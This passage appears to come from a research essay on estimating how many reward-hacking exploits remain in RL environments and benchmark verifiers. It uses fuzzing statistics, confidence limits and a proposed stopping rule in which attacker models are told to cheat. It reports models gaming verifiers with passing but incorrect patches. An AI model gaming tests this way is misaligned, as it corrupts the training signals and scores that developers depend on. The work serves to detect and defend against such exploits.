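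Sudden jumps caused other errors. One run on an image library stayed at about 2,000 paths for about 65 hours, then quickly rose to about 2,500. Greybox fuzzers do this when they find an input that opens up a new part of the program. A policy in training may behave similarly after it learns a new kind of exploit, and no count made beforehand would predict the jump.

Even so, the estimates were much better guides than the usual measure, the time since the last discovery. In a separate run on the same image library, the Good-Turing estimate of the discovery probability fell from 7 in a million after 12 hours (447 paths seen only once in 63.6 million inputs) to 0.8 in a million after 24 hours (95 paths in 124.8 million inputs). The time since AFL's latest path also fell, from 18 minutes to 31 seconds, which made discoveries appear to be speeding up when they were slowing down. AFL's built-in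 stopping rule, which waits for a whole cycle without a new path, would have ended the OpenSSL runs after six hours, but AFL found about 400 more paths in the next 94 hours.

This is good evidence that the methods work for thousands of paths and tens of millions of inputs, but much weaker evidence that they work for a dozen exploit mechanisms and a few hundred attacks.

### How much a clean result rules out

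When no attack succeeds, Good-Turing gives a discovery probability of zero, which is too good to be true. A confidence limit is more useful. If each attack succeeds with probability p, then n attacks all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that brings this down to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Attacks without a success | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
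| 3 | 63% |
| 49 | 5.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 attacks, 3/n is a good approximation.

Three failed attacks in a row are therefore weak evidence that no exploits remain, though hardening loops often stop after three. Zhong and colleagues ran one version of their loop without code access or shared patches. After it stopped this way, Gemini 3.1 Pro still succeeded in 20% of attempts without hints. An attacker with that success rate fails three times in a row about half the time.

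Zhong and colleagues' final KernelBench verifier withstood 49 unhinted attempts by Gemini, so the upper limit on that attacker's success rate is 5.9%. It also withstood 133 hinted attempts, which would lower the limit to 2.2% if they were independent. But these were about nine attempts at each of 15 published strategies. If attempts at the same strategy tend to succeed or fail together, there were effectively only 15 attempts, and the limit is 18%. The zeros from rounds 8, 11 and 13 can't be pooled either, because each round scored the same submissions.

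The limits also affect how to read Zeng and colleagues' finding that, after hardening, 201 of 295 exploitable tasks withstood three unhinted attacks by Claude Opus 5. For any one of the 201, the upper limit on the success rate is 63%. We can't pool the 603 failures to get a much lower limit, because the 201 tasks were selected because every attack on them failed.

The tasks that Opus exploited can be used to estimate roughly how many it missed. After hardening, it succeeded at least once on 96 tasks, and about 69% of its attempts on those tasks worked. If all the exploitable tasks were equally easy, Opus would have missed only about four of them with three attempts at each. Like Chao's figure, this is a minimum. If another hundred tasks each had a 1% success rate, Opus would have succeeded on only about three of them.

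In verifier-aware attacks, where Opus had the verifier's code, it succeeded at least once on 254 of the 310 hardened tasks across the three benchmarks. It failed all three attempts on the other 56. Even if all 56 are among the 201, Opus has already found an exploit for each of the other 145. Most of the 201 tasks therefore still have exploits, though they are hard for Opus to exploit without the code.

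### Errors in counting exploits

The calculations so far assume that every reported exploit is genuine. Rajan checked this by running every patch that passed the tests alongside the reference solution. When the attacker had seen none of the reference, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" (31%) were correct solutions. When it had seen part of the reference, as an example of what not to submit, only 4% were. For a small bug, the shortest change that passes the tests is often the right fix, and the attacker may also have reproduced some fixes from its training data.

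Such mistakes strongly affect estimates of what remains. If two of the five mechanisms seen once in the earlier example were really honest solutions, the discovery probability would fall from 2.5% to 1.5%. Chao's estimate would fall from about six to about two, because it depends on the square of f1.

The opposite mistake is to treat every difference from the reference as cheating. Across Sonnet 5.5's three runs, an average of 57.8% of the tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference on some input, but only 21.8% accepted one that differed on an input the bug report mentioned. The first figure probably includes some legitimate alternatives, and the second may leave out some real exploits. Both omit exploits that nobody recognises. Böhme similarly notes that in fuzzing, any statistical guarantee covers only the kinds of error that the checking software can detect.

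The number of exploitable tasks can also change without any new attacks. The terminal-benchmark audit for which Zhong and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues give different counts first appeared in a data set described by Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*. They report the same 3,632 successful hacks but a third count of exploitable tasks:

| Publication | Exploitable tasks | Tasks audited | Exploitable in Terminal Bench 2.0 |
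|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues, April | 331 | 1,860 | 14 of 89 |
| Zhong and colleagues, June | 323 | 1,968 | 13 of 89 |
| Zeng and colleagues, October | 409 | 1,860 | 47 of 89 |

The number of tasks audited changed because the figure of 1,968 counts the collections' 108 shared tasks twice. Duplicates do not explain the rise to 409, since removing them lowered the April count only from 348 to 331, and Terminal Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks in every version. The rule for calling a task exploitable may have changed. Anyone comparing the June and October percentages would see a rise from 16% to 22% and might wrongly conclude that the benchmarks had become easier to exploit.

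The estimate depends just as much on the choice of categories. Bercovich and colleagues sort the hacks into 11 broad kinds, the rarest of which has 38 examples. Since no kind appears only once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance of finding a new kind would be zero. But they also describe the exploits as specific to each task, so a finer classification would contain many kinds that appear only once. An estimate of zero can therefore mean that the categories are too broad.

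### A stopping rule

Developers should decide on a stopping rule before they run the final test. If they test after every patch and stop at the first clean result, meaning that no attack succeeds, they will eventually get one by luck. Suppose attacks have a true success rate of 1% and none of the patches lowers it. A batch of 299 attacks has about a 5% chance of being clean, but the chance that at least one of ten such batches is clean is about 40%. To keep that overall chance near 5%, each batch would need about 530 attacks.

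The final attacks should also be separate from the ones that guided the patching. When there are multiple tasks, the developers need results for each one, because an attack success rate of 1% across 100 tasks may mean that 99 are secure and one is exploited on every attempt.

For the library task, a reasonable rule might be:

1. The developers freeze the environment. The attackers are the current policy and the strongest available model from a different developer, both with instructions to cheat.
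2. Each attacker makes 300 independent attempts without help and 300 with sight of the verifier's code, all with the same limit on time and computing.
3. No attempt earns the reward without fixing the program. Somebody checks every apparent success by running the submitted program beside a correct one.
4. Two different models each make 300 honest attempts on the original version and 300 on the final version. For neither model does the legitimate solve rate fall by more than a set amount, such as five percentage points.

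If an environment passes, each attacker's success rate at each level of access is below 1%, with 95% confidence in each case. The allowance in the fourth condition can't be much tighter with this many attempts, because at a solve rate of around 95%, chance alone can produce a difference of three or four percentage points.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Zeng and colleagues' loop cost an average of $1.45 per Terminal Bench task in recorded model charges, including up to 45 attacks and all the repairs. Several hundred attacks by the same cheap model would probably cost tens of dollars at most, though stronger attackers would cost more.

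The verifier-aware part of the second condition is much harder to meet, since only 56 of Zeng and colleagues' 310 tasks withstood even three verifier-aware attempts. If a task keeps failing this part, developers can redesign the task, leave it out of training, or accept the risk and state the failure rate.

A 1% limit may be enough for a benchmark, where it could distort a score by about one point, but it is too loose for training. Lu and colleagues' policy makes 256 attempts between updates. To keep the chance of an exploit in those attempts below 5%, the success rate has to be under 0.02%, and establishing that would take about 15,000 attacks with no successes. A training run also includes thousands of updates, and each one changes the policy. Developers who stop patching before training therefore still need to monitor the policy's high-scoring attempts, and they should repeat the test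 whenever the policy has clearly improved or somebody has changed the environment.
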